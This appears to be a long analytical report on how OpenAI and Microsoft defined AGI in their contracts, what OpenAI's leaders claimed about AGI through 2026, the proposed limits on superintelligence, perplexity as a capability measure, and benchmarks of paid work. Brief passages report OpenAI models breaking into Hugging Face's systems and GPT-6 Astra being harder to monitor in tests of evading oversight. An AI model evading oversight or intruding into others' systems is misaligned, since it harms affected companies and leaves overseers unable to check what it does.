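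In 2019, OpenAI described AGI one way in public and another way in its contract with Microsoft. The announcement described a system that could master a field to the level of a world expert and master more fields than any one person, like a tool combining the skills of Curie, Turing and Bach. The contract became public in 2026 as an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. According to *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026), the 36-page contract defines AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work", which is the Charter definition in the singular. A system with expert knowledge that needed constant supervision could have fit the announcement's description without meeting the contract's definition, because it would not have been highly autonomous.

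### The $100 billion test

In December 2024 The Information reported, based on documents OpenAI had distributed to investors, that the two companies had agreed on a very different test in 2023. According to a summary of the report quoted by Willison, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems had "the ability to generate the maximum total profits" to which its earliest investors, including Microsoft, were entitled. Those profits came to about $100 billion. Later reports called this threshold "sufficient AGI", to distinguish it from AGI in the Charter's sense.

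The $100 billion figure makes more sense given that OpenAI had capped what its early investors could earn. In effect, OpenAI could withhold AGI from Microsoft only once it could pay those investors everything it owed them. Court documents make this more plausible. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) reports that Microsoft's planning documents from early 2023 set a target of $92 billion, about seven times the roughly $13 billion it had invested. If the $92 billion was part of the $100 billion, Microsoft was due nearly all of that total, although the two figures may not count the same thing.

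Maxwell (2024), in *Leaked Documents Show OpenAI Has a Very Clear Definition of ‘AGI’*, shortened the test to a system that can generate at least $100 billion in profits. Even this version is less clear than the headline suggests, because "can generate" refers to profits that OpenAI hasn't yet earned, and somebody would have to forecast them. The reported wording also sets no time limit, so a system that earned $5 billion a year would qualify after twenty years, if it weren't replaced first.

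The leak also doesn't show whether the profit test replaced the board's decision or applied alongside it. The board kept its power to decide until the autumn of 2025, so the contract may have had two thresholds with different consequences. If so, OpenAI's public account was accurate but left out a test that mattered a great deal to its largest partner.

### The expert panel of October 2025

OpenAI and Microsoft announced new terms on 28 October 2025, the day OpenAI completed its restructuring. If OpenAI declared AGI, an "independent expert panel" would now verify the declaration, so the board's decision was no longer enough (OpenAI, 2025; Microsoft, 2025). The panel would only verify a declaration, so OpenAI still had to make one first.

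The new terms also reduced what a declaration could do. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, including models built after AGI, so OpenAI could no longer use AGI to cut it off from its best technology. A verified declaration would still have ended three things:

- Microsoft's exclusive rights, including Azure's position as the only cloud through which outside software could connect to OpenAI's models
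- the share of its revenue that OpenAI paid to Microsoft
- Microsoft's access to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which would otherwise end in 2030

The research provision also covered models that OpenAI intended only for research or internal use. It would apparently have covered an automated researcher that OpenAI never sold.

The Decoder objected that the companies hadn't disclosed the panel's members, its criteria or a clear definition of AGI, and that the two firms with the most at stake were making the decision. The objection was fair, since outsiders didn't know, for instance, whether each company would pick one panelist and those two would pick a third, as is common in commercial arbitration. In a joint statement in February 2026, Microsoft and OpenAI wrote that the "contractual definition of AGI" and the process for deciding whether OpenAI had achieved it were unchanged, but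 they didn't say what the definition was. The 2019 contract, published a few months later, contains the original wording, but the 2025 agreement may not have repeated it.

### How the clause ended

The companies amended the agreement again on 27 April 2026. Microsoft's licence would still run through 2032 but would no longer be exclusive, and OpenAI could sell all its products through any cloud provider. Microsoft would stop paying OpenAI a share of its revenue (Associated Press, *Microsoft cuts OpenAI revenue share*, 2026). OpenAI (2026) wrote that it would go on paying Microsoft the same percentage of its revenue through 2030, up to a total cap, and that these payments would be "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft (2026) published the same terms.

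Neither announcement mentions AGI. Willison took the phrase about technology progress to mean that the clause was no longer in force, as did Directions on Microsoft (2026), an advisory firm's website. *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* was more careful and called the phrase an "apparent reference" to the clause.

They were almost certainly right about the money, since that is what the phrase describes. Microsoft also had no exclusive rights left that a declaration could end. But the announcement does not mention the confidential research methods. If the October provision survived, the panel could still have had one small role until 2030. The best public evidence that the provision did not survive is Brockman's remark in September 2026 that contracts no longer depended on the term.

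OpenAI gained much of what a verified declaration of AGI would have given it, without declaring AGI. Microsoft lost its exclusivity at once. In return, AGI could no longer stop OpenAI's payments to Microsoft, which OpenAI agreed to keep making through 2030 unless it reached the cap first.

### Two systems under four versions

The versions differ most clearly when applied to systems that are good at different things. One hypothetical OpenAI system, the Generalist, outperforms people at most paid work without supervision. Three rivals release equally good systems within months, competition drives the price down to little more than the cost of the chips and electricity, and OpenAI makes a total profit of only $2 billion. A second hypothetical system, the Specialist, only designs drugs, but it can earn OpenAI $100 billion because patents keep competitors out.

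| Terms | Generalist | Specialist |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | The board can declare AGI, and Microsoft gets no licence to the system | Not AGI, so the licence covers it |
| 2023, on the profit test alone | Not AGI, so the licence covers it | AGI, so Microsoft gets no licence to it |
| October 2025, if the panel used the 2019 definition | Microsoft can use it through 2032 but loses its exclusivity, revenue share and research access | No change |
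| April 2026 | Licence through 2032, payments through 2030 up to the cap | The same |

In both cases, the profit test and the 2019 definition lead to opposite conclusions. The Specialist is plausible. Alphabet, Google's parent company, made a net profit of about $100 billion in 2024, mostly from advertising, and few people took that as evidence of AGI.

The Generalist exposes a worse problem. OpenAI's mission is to make AGI benefit everyone, and selling a system to anyone at cost would go a long way towards that. Yet the cheaper the system became, the further OpenAI would be from the profit that counted as AGI. In defence of the test, a contract needs a threshold that the parties can apply, not a theory of intelligence, and accountants can count profits more easily than anyone can measure autonomy. But part of that advantage is lost because the reported wording refers to the ability to make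 profits, which is harder to establish than profits already made.

Under the April 2026 terms, the two systems differ only in how much revenue they bring in. OpenAI pays Microsoft 20 per cent of revenue, according to *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft*. If the Specialist took in $150 billion by 2030, Microsoft's share would be $30 billion, or less if the cap, which the companies haven't disclosed, were lower.

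### Who stood to gain from a declaration

Under the 2019 terms, declaring AGI would have let OpenAI keep its most capable system for itself or offer it to Microsoft's competitors. According to The Daily Star's *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract*, OpenAI had insisted on the provision. It may have seemed a small concession to Microsoft in 2019, when the company was investing $1 billion and probably thought AGI was a long way off. By 2025 Microsoft had invested more than $13 billion, and Fortune (2025) reports that it worried OpenAI might declare AGI prematurely. Many people saw OpenAI's sole power to decide as leverage for ending or changing Microsoft's rights.

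The October 2025 terms left a smaller but still large amount at stake. If OpenAI's revenue had been $50 billion a year and the 20 per cent share had applied to all of it, OpenAI would have paid Microsoft $10 billion for each year that the panel withheld its approval. Microsoft owned about 27 per cent of OpenAI, so if the payments had stopped, it would have recovered roughly $2.7 billion a year through the value of its shares. It would still have been $7.3 billion a year worse off, so it had good reason to resist a declaration.

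The October agreement gave Microsoft a reason to welcome a declaration of AGI. It allowed Microsoft to pursue AGI independently, but if Microsoft used OpenAI's technology to do so, it had to keep the computing power for its models below certain thresholds until OpenAI declared AGI. Those thresholds were far above the size of the systems used to train leading models at the time, so the limit probably didn't restrict Microsoft much.

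These incentives help to explain why neither company pressed for a precise public definition. Suppose a successful declaration of AGI would have been worth $50 billion to OpenAI, at Microsoft's expense, but the wording was so vague that both sides' lawyers gave a declaration a 20 per cent chance of surviving in court. The threat of one would then have been worth about $10 billion in negotiations, ignoring legal costs. A precise definition would have made the threat worthless if OpenAI's systems plainly failed it, and worth the full $50 billion if they plainly passed. Each company would want precision only if it expected to gain from it, and for most of the period neither could be sure. The friction over OpenAI's unpublished paper on levels of AGI fits this pattern.

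The 2019 agreement may also have been vague simply because it is hard to write a test for a technology that doesn't exist yet. Parties to a contract often deal with this problem by naming someone to decide later, and the agreement named OpenAI's board. This was reasonable when AGI seemed remote, but became less so as the board's decision came to affect billions of dollars a year.

### Did the contract shape what OpenAI's leaders said?

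If Heath was right that OpenAI was lowering the bar for AGI to escape Microsoft's terms, its leaders should have emphasized that AGI was near while a declaration could still free the company, then lost interest after October 2025. One could also argue that the contract had nearly the opposite effect and made them cautious, in which case they should have avoided saying that OpenAI had built AGI until the clause was gone.

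The best evidence that the contract affected OpenAI's language is a footnote in Altman's *Three Observations*, from February 2025, which disclaims any effect on the Microsoft agreement. Somebody had evidently considered how the post might look in a dispute. But the footnote supports only the theory that the contract made OpenAI cautious, because Altman would hardly have included the disclaimer if he had wanted to lower the contractual bar for AGI.

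Altman's remark that "okay, fine, we built AGIs" fits neither theory well. It came out in December 2025, seven weeks after the new terms removed most of OpenAI's reason to declare AGI and four months before the clause ended. Defenders of the caution theory can reply that the remark carried little legal risk by then, since only a formal declaration approved by the panel could change Microsoft's rights. If so, the contract lost much of its power over OpenAI's language in October 2025, and April 2026 is the wrong date for testing the theory.

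The contract is an even weaker explanation for the complaints about the word. The Decoder noted that it was odd for Altman to call AGI "not a super useful term" in August 2025 and then help make billions of dollars depend on it in October. In February 2025, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had also dismissed the practice of companies claiming AGI milestones for themselves, which he had an obvious interest in discouraging. But the clause had been in force for more than five years when Altman began to complain in late 2024, so its existence can't explain why he started then.

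What OpenAI's leaders said about AGI in interviews often had little to do with what its lawyers wrote. In the December podcast, Altman said "we never defined that". Ten weeks later, OpenAI and Microsoft assured investors and customers in their joint statement that the contractual definition had not changed.

OpenAI's leaders became bolder about AGI after April 2026. That month Brockman described AGI as something that text models would lead to, and in September he said he thought OpenAI had reached it. The end of the clause may have made this easier to say, but OpenAI also released Astra in those months, and a much better model could explain his change of mind equally well.

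Other events around April also make the dates hard to interpret. In February Amazon had announced plans to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, and Directions on Microsoft recalls that Microsoft "made some noises" about disputing OpenAI's related cloud deal with Amazon, though it didn't sue. OpenAI therefore had a pressing reason to end Microsoft's exclusivity that was unrelated to the definition of AGI. Two weeks after the new agreement, Nadella testified in Musk's case, in which the companies' statements about AGI and profit could become evidence against them. If Brockman had made his September claim about a model released in March, while the panel was still in place, it would have been much stronger evidence that the contract wasn't restraining OpenAI's leaders.

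## AGI said to have arrived, and limits proposed for superintelligence, 2026

In December 2025 Altman proposed that everyone agree AGI had gone "whooshing by". Over the next nine months he and Brockman made stronger and weaker versions of that claim, and in September 2026 Brockman told reporters he thought OpenAI had reached AGI. In November the two published an essay about the next threshold, superintelligence, that proposed limits on how far it should go beyond people.

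### "A spiritual statement"

Altman went a little further than "whooshing by" in Forbes' *The Alchemist of AI* (2026), a profile in the magazine's February/March issue, when he said that "we basically have built AGI, or very close to it". A few days later he said he had meant this "as a spiritual statement, not a literal one", according to Techyes' *Sam Altman kinda-sorta-almost declares AGI*, a copy of a short note from The Verge. He said AGI would still take "a lot of medium-sized breakthroughs", though not a big one.

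The correction leaves little of the original claim. Nobody can show that a spiritual claim to have built AGI is false, as they could with a literal one. If a lot of breakthroughs were still missing, OpenAI wasn't "very close" in the ordinary sense unless Altman expected them to come quickly, which he probably did. In New Delhi that February he said that AGI felt "pretty close at this point", that the world wasn't prepared, and that the pace was "stressful and anxiety-inducing", according to Tech Newsday's *Sam Altman says world "not prepared" as AGI feels close* (2026).

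In early April Brockman told Kantrowitz that OpenAI had "line of sight to much better models coming this year". On 26 April, the day before OpenAI and Microsoft announced the terms that ended the AGI clause, Altman published the company's new principles. He restated the mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, but he didn't define AGI. He said the goal was to put "truly general AI" in the hands of as many people as possible, which suggests that he didn't think existing AI was truly general. In the same paragraph he warned that "a small handful of companies" might use and control superintelligence. OpenAI also promised in the document to be transparent about when, how and why its operating principles change.

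In June, Altman and Pachocki set out another plan, for what they called the company's third phase. They reaffirmed the commitment to AGI, again on the condition that it should benefit everyone, according to TechRadar's *'Entirely automating everything is not the future we want'*. The headline's quotation is compatible with the Charter definition, since a system could outperform people at most paid work without people handing all of that work over to it.

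### Eighty per cent of the way

Heath (2026) interviewed OpenAI's leaders at length for *Inside OpenAI's Reboot*, published in Time on 26 August. Altman forecast that before the end of 2026 OpenAI would have a system he considered AGI, so he evidently didn't think it had one yet. Mark Chen, the company's head of research, estimated that it was about 80 per cent of the way to AGI. Infobae's *Qué es la inteligencia artificial general* (2026), a Spanish-language explainer, reports both remarks and warns that Chen's figure is an internal estimate, not a scientific measurement.

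Chen's figure is hard to use even as an estimate, because its meaning depends on what he was counting. If he meant years of work, OpenAI had been going for ten years and eight months, so the remaining fifth would take until about spring 2029. If he meant some ability that doubles every four months, the remaining fifth would take less than six weeks. Altman's forecast falls between those dates. Chen may have meant only that most of the hard problems were solved, in which case the number adds no information.

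Altman's forecast is more definite because it has a deadline, but he also decides whether it has come true. Commentators disagreed about what he had forecast. Latent Space's *OpenAI to reach AGI bar by end-2026* (2026), from a newsletter for AI engineers, took him to mean that OpenAI would "declare AGI achieved internally" by December. In Infobae's account, he forecast only that OpenAI would have an AGI system, which it could have without formally declaring it.

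Altman linked the forecast to Astra, which OpenAI had not yet released. In one demonstration for Time, 16 Astra agents divided up a research-level mathematics problem, worked on the parts and assembled a possible proof. Altman expected Astra to be the company's first model able to "invent new things" in a way that mattered, and he considered that ability especially close to his idea of AGI. A year earlier, he had stressed continual learning when explaining why GPT-5 wasn't AGI. A model could have either ability without the other, so testing GPT-5's successor for continual learning would not have measured the ability he was emphasizing by August 2026.

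### The Astra briefing

OpenAI briefed reporters on GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Their accounts differ on how strong a claim Brockman made, partly because he made several claims. In the New Stack report that Siegler quotes, he called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and suggested that people might look back on Astra as the model that marked its arrival. According to Fried, he said, "I think it might be about this model." The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026), which draws on the Washington Post, reports his firmest claim. He left it to readers to decide whether Astra qualified for them, then added, "I think we're there." He ended the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era."

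Brockman also predicted that if people look back in a couple of years and ask when AGI was created, the answer will be "about this time". Wired reported the remark, and Gizmodo's *OpenAI Claims We're in the AGI Era With Release of GPT-6 Astra* repeats it. This is the only part of what he said that could later be proved wrong, since a pollster could ask AI researchers the question in September 2028. But the prediction is about opinion, and by then researchers may have settled on a definition that Astra doesn't meet.

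Asked about a formal declaration of AGI, Brockman didn't answer yes or no. He said AGI was now a "mission concept or spiritual concept", and Altman had also used the word "spiritual" to soften his remark to Forbes. No contract depended on a declaration any longer, but making one would still have ended the Charter's promise to assist a rival.

Brockman said that AGI had come in bits and pieces rather than in the one big moment he had once predicted, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*. He had assumed such a moment in his 2019 announcement of the Microsoft partnership, where he separated "pre-AGI" technologies from the rest.

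His explanation is believable, and Pachocki had made much the same point a year earlier. But OpenAI could still have named a threshold in a gradual process, as the law does by setting a voting age.

Forlini reports that Brockman thought computer use, Astra's ability to operate ordinary programs as a person does, could count as the start of the AGI era. He had been thinking about the idea since he started at OpenAI in 2015. Fried reports that in OpenAI's demonstration video, Astra formatted a legal contract and built a 3D game while it searched for food and booked a tennis court. The video is weak evidence of the autonomy the Charter requires, because it doesn't show how often a person would have to correct the contract.

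### How people responded

Siegler concluded that Brockman was treating AGI as "a marketing term". He found OpenAI flippant and blamed it for much of the confusion around the word. He objected that headlines would suggest things had changed overnight when they hadn't. As an example, he said his computer still couldn't automatically get his mother home from the airport, even though AGI had supposedly arrived.

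The setting supports him, because Brockman was launching a product and Fried's headline used Brockman's closing line. But a marketing department would probably have left out the "gray, fuzzy thing" and the invitation to disagree. Talk of AGI also had a downside that week, because many people were already worried about the pace of AI after OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July. Brockman could easily have believed what he said and also known that it would help sell Astra.

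Siegler thought another part of the briefing mattered more. OpenAI said Astra was the first model for which earlier models had played a significant role in supervising the training, which ran on more than 100,000 specialized chips. If this kind of work accelerates, he wrote, it would arguably be far more important than any declaration of AGI. Three days later, OpenAI gave figures on the same development when it announced its research intern.

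The psychologist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of claims about language models, disputed that Astra was AGI. Other responses were more mixed. Fried noted that nobody yet knew how well Astra would do such advanced tasks in the real world without critical errors, and ARC Prize, whose test produced the most striking score, had declined to treat it as proof. This caution seems right, because people outside OpenAI had hardly used the model when Brockman spoke. The company was releasing it first to a limited set of organizations.

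Some of the disagreement came from the definitions that reporters supplied. The Next Web wrote that OpenAI defines AGI as systems "generally smarter than humans", which is the 2023 definition, and Astra arguably meets it. Forlini wrote that OpenAI had once defined AGI as a system that can do *all* economically valuable work at least as well as people. The Charter requires only most of it, and no model that works through a computer could meet Forlini's version, because some of that work is physical. Readers of the two articles who accepted Brockman's invitation to decide for themselves would probably have reached opposite conclusions. He could have prevented that by saying which definition he meant.

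### Limits relative to people

By the autumn Altman was speaking mostly about control. In September he told the United Nations Security Council that nobody should train an AI system without a strong case that it would remain under human control, and in early November he wrote that "people should not cede control of the future to superintelligence", according to The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAI's Sam Altman*. He added that this requirement "should ultimately constrain AI progress".

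On 30 November he and Brockman developed the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. The essay contains the word "superintelligence" seven times and doesn't contain "AGI" at all, three months after Brockman had welcomed reporters to the AGI era and one month before Altman's deadline for a system he would call AGI. Altman and Brockman proposed two principles for standards that all developers would share:

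- There should be "evolving limits" on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people.
- Developers should have to show that they have sufficient safeguards before they pass each of a series of capability thresholds.

The argument for the limits is that even a perfectly aligned AI, one whose goals are the ones its makers intended, might be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding. For example, a government might ask such a system to redesign its pension scheme. The system is aligned, but its plan depends on reasoning that no official can follow. The officials can reject the plan, but if earlier plans have worked, they will accept it. After twenty years of this, they still have a formal veto but no longer make the decisions in any useful sense.

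One could object that people already keep control over things they don't understand. Few passengers could explain how an aeroplane stays up, but they can choose airlines with good safety records and vote for governments that inspect them. This works because crashes are obvious and some people do understand aeroplanes. A bad pension scheme may take forty years to fail, and with a superintelligence there would be no human engineers to ask. The original argument looks strongest for slow decisions that are hard to reverse, and weaker for something like a new drug, which doctors can test on patients without knowing why it works.

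Altman and Brockman would let the limits rise as safety techniques improve and "as human capabilities grow". They don't say whether those capabilities include the AI a person uses, though Altman's December 2025 definition of superintelligence included it. If the AI counts, each better AI tool would raise the limit on the next AI, so the limits wouldn't restrain AI much. If the limits are based on people without AI, they would barely rise, and OpenAI might reach them soon.

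In a post that NDTV Profit reproduces, Altman called the proposal "a high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot, and admitted that it was "not a natural position" for him to be excited about. For the time being, he expected alignment and "monitorability" to limit progress. Monitorability is how well people can tell what a model is doing and why, at present mostly by reading the reasoning it writes out before answering. In the essay, it is the main criterion for passing the first threshold. Fried reports that at the September briefing OpenAI acknowledged that Astra was harder to monitor than earlier models in tests of whether it could evade oversight, and that the company called the decline serious.

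In 2024 Altman had said the serious dangers would come with superintelligence rather than AGI, but he made no commitment about that stage. OpenAI now had a principle for it and a proposed measure, but still no number or date, and it didn't promise to observe a limit if its rivals refused. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control to it, and that every leading laboratory should be willing to make the same commitment. The Charter, by contrast, gave an example of what would trigger its promise to assist a rival.

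### What perplexity measures

Altman and Brockman called perplexity their "closest approximation of model IQ". Pachocki (2026) had argued for this measure in *Perplexity and Intelligence* on 22 November and released OpenAI's own scores, which laboratories normally keep secret.

Language models handle text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point in a text, a model gives a probability to every token that might come next. Perplexity depends on the probabilities that it gave to the tokens that really did come next. If those were p₁ for the first token, p₂ for the second and so on up to pₙ, then:

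log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) ÷ n

perplexity = e raised to the power of the log-perplexity

Suppose a text has four tokens and a model gave them probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.8 and 0.1. The product of the four is 0.01, so the log-perplexity is −ln(0.01) ÷ 4, or 1.15, and the perplexity is 3.16. This is about the same uncertainty as choosing among three equally likely tokens each time. A better model might give the same tokens 0.5, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.2. The product is then 0.04, the log-perplexity 0.80 and the perplexity 2.24. A model that treats all tokens as equally likely has a perplexity equal to the size of its vocabulary. *Evaluation*, a chapter of an online guide to language models, gives the example of a model with a perplexity of about 248,320 before training.

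OpenAI calculates its scores on a fixed snapshot of company code that it keeps out of the training data, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* lists the abilities that Pachocki associated with particular scores. The middle columns below are calculated from the log-perplexities using the formula, assuming OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual.

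| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability given to the right token | Ability that appeared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.7 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.5 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| A later model | about 0.76 | 2.1 | 47% | Answers to long-standing problems in mathematics |
| Expected next | 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 | 50–51% | Unknown |

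The small improvements per token multiply over a long text. If the difference is 0.08 per token, GPT-4 gives a 100-token passage a probability about 3,000 times higher than GPT-3.5 does.

Models that predict better should also be more capable. When the next token is the total of a column of figures, the only reliable way to predict it is to add up the column. Understanding a proof helps a model predict its last line. Pachocki argues that the other methods developers use, such as fine-tuning, mostly draw out intelligence that a model gained while it learned to predict, so he regards progress in prediction as the best guide to progress in AI. He thinks AI research might produce an avalanche of fundamental advances in training models to predict "as soon as 2027".

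### What a score can and cannot show

Perplexity misses nearly everything that happens to a model after pretraining, the stage in which it learns to predict text. Pachocki acknowledged this in a list of caveats reproduced in Mint's *Explained*. When a model reasons step by step before it answers, its abilities increase drastically but its perplexity doesn't change. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores, although they came out almost three years apart. If developers had agreed in 2023 on a limit slightly beyond GPT-4, it would have stopped GPT-4.5, which was simply larger, and probably let through the reasoning models that were better at most things.

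Scores from different companies aren't directly comparable either, because each company splits text into tokens in its own way. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each giving it a log-probability of −90. If one company's software splits the passage into 100 tokens and the other's into 90, their log-perplexities are 0.90 and 1.00. That gap is bigger than the one between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, although neither model is better. *The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark* describes a correction that amounts to dividing both totals by the same number of tokens. OpenAI's own graph may need such a correction, since Mowshowitz notes that the company changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

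The choice of text is harder to correct for. A model trained mostly on code will do better on a test made of code than one trained on novels and legal judgments, whatever else the two models can do. Developers could agree on a common text, but they would have to keep it secret, because a model that had seen it in training would predict it almost perfectly.

Even when two models are tested on the same text, the one with the lower perplexity needn't be right more often. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* attributes this objection to researchers at Google DeepMind. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026), a paper for the ICML machine-learning conference, shows mathematically that a model which becomes more confident must also become more accurate by a matching amount, or its perplexity will get worse. Suppose two models answer ten yes-or-no questions.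 One gets nine right but is always 99.9 per cent sure of its answer, so its single mistake raises its perplexity to 2.00. The other gets only eight right but is always 80 per cent sure, and its perplexity is 1.65. For some purposes it is sensible to prefer the second model, since its confidence matches its accuracy. But someone who used perplexity to find out which model could solve more problems would pick the wrong one.

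A score also can't predict what a model will be able to do. Pachocki wrote that it wasn't obvious in advance that particular abilities would appear at particular scores, and that OpenAI doesn't know what to expect between 0.68 and 0.70 and may not be testing for it. He added that nobody knows the lowest possible score. Some of any text is unpredictable, so the score can't reach zero, and near the floor a small improvement would mean a larger leap in intelligence. If the floor were 0.60, a fall from 0.80 to 0.70 would remove half of the avoidable error, and a further fall of 0.05 would remove half of the rest. Limits set at equal intervals would therefore allow increasingly large jumps in ability between them.

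This ignorance is also the best argument for using the measure as a warning. A test of hacking skill measures only that skill, but a developer who sees a record-low perplexity score can infer that the model may have abilities nobody has thought to test for. Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, called perplexity a natural metric for setting limits. Mowshowitz wants rival laboratories to publish their scores even if the numbers aren't comparable at first, because the trend across each company's own models would still be informative. Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies AI trends, worried that the shape of OpenAI's curve, which falls steeply in 2026, was an artifact of how the company measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that OpenAI admits its test text is small.

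Perplexity differs from IQ in that an IQ score ranks a person against other people, while perplexity doesn't compare a model with anyone. Altman and Brockman need such a comparison because they want limits on superintelligence "relative to people". Researchers could measure a human score, as Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, did in 1951 when he estimated how predictable English is by having people guess the next letter of a text. But if OpenAI repeated the experiment with tokens of its own code, most people would probably do worse than GPT-3.5, which nobody considered a superintelligence in 2022. The comparison with people would have to come from the "other evaluations" that OpenAI would use alongside perplexity, which the essay doesn't name.

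## Which of OpenAI's past claims about AGI can be checked

The table below lists eight claims about AGI that OpenAI's leaders made between January 2024 and September 2026, with verdicts as of early December 2026. To be checkable, a claim must specify what must be true, by when, and who or what decides. Most of these claims lack at least one of the three.

| Claim | Definition in force | Evidence needed | Who judges | Verdict |
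|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024: AGI will change the world "much less than we all think" (Altman) | None given | A date of arrival and a measure of change | Nobody named | Not checkable |
| July 2024: OpenAI is "on the cusp" of Level 2 (its leaders) | Problem-solving as good as that of a person with a doctorate and no tools | Both sets of scores on the same new problems in many fields | OpenAI | Not checkable |
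| November 2024: in five years people will say AGI came and went (Altman) | None given | What people say about AGI in 2029 | Nobody named | Open until November 2029 |
| January 2025: OpenAI knows how to build AGI (Altman) | AGI "as we have traditionally understood it" | An AGI built without further breakthroughs | Nobody named | Not checkable |
| January 2025: agents might materially change what companies produce in 2025 (Altman) | None for "materially" | Output of companies with and without agents | Anyone with the data | Failed |
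| October 2025: an AI research intern by September 2026 (Pachocki) | Speeds up researchers; from 2026, does tasks of a few days under human direction | Success rates on tasks of that length | OpenAI | Confirmed by OpenAI, on the 2026 wording |
| August 2026: a system Altman considers AGI before the end of 2026 (Altman) | Altman's own, unpublished | Altman's word | Altman | Open until 31 December 2026 |
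| September 2026: "I think we're there" (Brockman) | None, left to the listener | Depends on the listener | The listener | Not checkable |

The claim about agents is the only one that has failed. In October 2025 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI launched the Remote Labor Index (RLI), a test made of real freelance projects. The best agent finished 2.5 per cent of them to a standard that a client would accept, and OpenAI's ChatGPT agent finished 1.25 per cent, according to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*. Altman's later account also counts against the claim. In Business Standard's *AI progress 'astonishing', driving 'new renaissance'* (2026), he recalls that at the start of 2026 people used models for some coding but not usually to build entire applications. If so, agents can't have changed what most companies produced in 2025. Because he wrote "might",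 Altman could reply that he never promised anything, but it seems fairer to him to treat the claim as a real forecast and mark it wrong, since a forecast that no outcome could contradict would be worthless.

When Altman claimed in January 2025 that OpenAI knew how to build AGI, nobody outside the company could verify it. But a year later he said AGI still needed "a lot of medium-sized breakthroughs", which suggests that OpenAI had not known how to build it. In 2025 he may have meant only that OpenAI knew the general approach.

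The Level 2 claim had some evidence. When OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024, it reported that people with doctorates had correctly answered about 70 per cent of the questions in GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test in physics, chemistry and biology, and that o1 had correctly answered about 78 per cent. That is doctorate-level performance on exam questions in three sciences, but it isn't evidence about law or history. The claim that OpenAI was "on the cusp" of Level 2 also had no date, so a ten-year wait wouldn't have proved the company's leaders wrong.

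Checking Altman's claim that AGI would arrive with little effect requires an arrival date, and OpenAI's leaders have given several, from December 2025 to the end of 2026. Altman suggested at DealBook that the effect would be small for the first two years. That period would end in December 2027 counting from the earliest date and in December 2028 counting from the latest, and the job market could change a lot in between.

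Altman will judge his end-of-year forecast himself. In the 1 December conversation that Business Standard reported, he said OpenAI's next class of models would be the smartest thing humanity knows of in the universe. The newspaper's report doesn't mention AGI.

### How much paid work AI can do

GDPval, OpenAI's test of economically valuable work, has 1,320 tasks from nine industries, and professionals with an average of 14 years' experience helped develop them, according to Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. For each task, a model produces work such as a document, slide deck or spreadsheet, and experts compare it with a professional's version. When OpenAI launched the test in September 2025, it said that GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 were "already approaching" expert quality, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI says GPT 5 stacks up to humans*. In December the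 company said that GPT-5.2 had beaten or tied with professionals in 70.9 per cent of comparisons.

That looks close to the Charter definition, at least for office work. But GPT-5.2 finished only 2.5 per cent of the RLI's projects, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. In both tests, human graders compare the AI's work with a professional's, so most of the difference must come from the tasks. In a GDPval task, the model is given what it needs and typically produces one or two office files. An RLI project might require a 3D model of a ring and matching photorealistic pictures of it in two kinds of gold, all following the client's specifications.

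TechRepublic and Tech Trenches were right that OpenAI left GDPval out of the Astra launch. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* has 40 rows of test results, none of them for GDPval, and gives no reason for the omission. One possible reason is that Astra did worse on it than its predecessor. When Artificial Analysis ran its own tests, Astra scored roughly 80 Elo points below its predecessor on an economically weighted benchmark, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. A gap of that size means that judges would prefer the older model's work about 61 per cent of the time. The article doesn't name the benchmark, but it is probably Artificial Analysis's own version of GDPval, which is part of its index. If OpenAI's graders had found a similar decline, publishing it would have been awkward on the day Brockman welcomed reporters to the AGI era. OpenAI may also have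 thought that GDPval no longer separated good models from better ones.

The RLI is the best independent measure of how well AI does paid remote work. It contains 240 projects by freelancers on Upwork, an online marketplace. They were chosen from 550 projects by 358 freelancers because they were complete and of professional quality. A project took the freelancer 28.9 hours on average, and the median was 11.5 hours. Three trained evaluators compare the AI's work with the freelancer's and decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept it. Scale Labs reports that the evaluators agree 94.4 per cent of the time.

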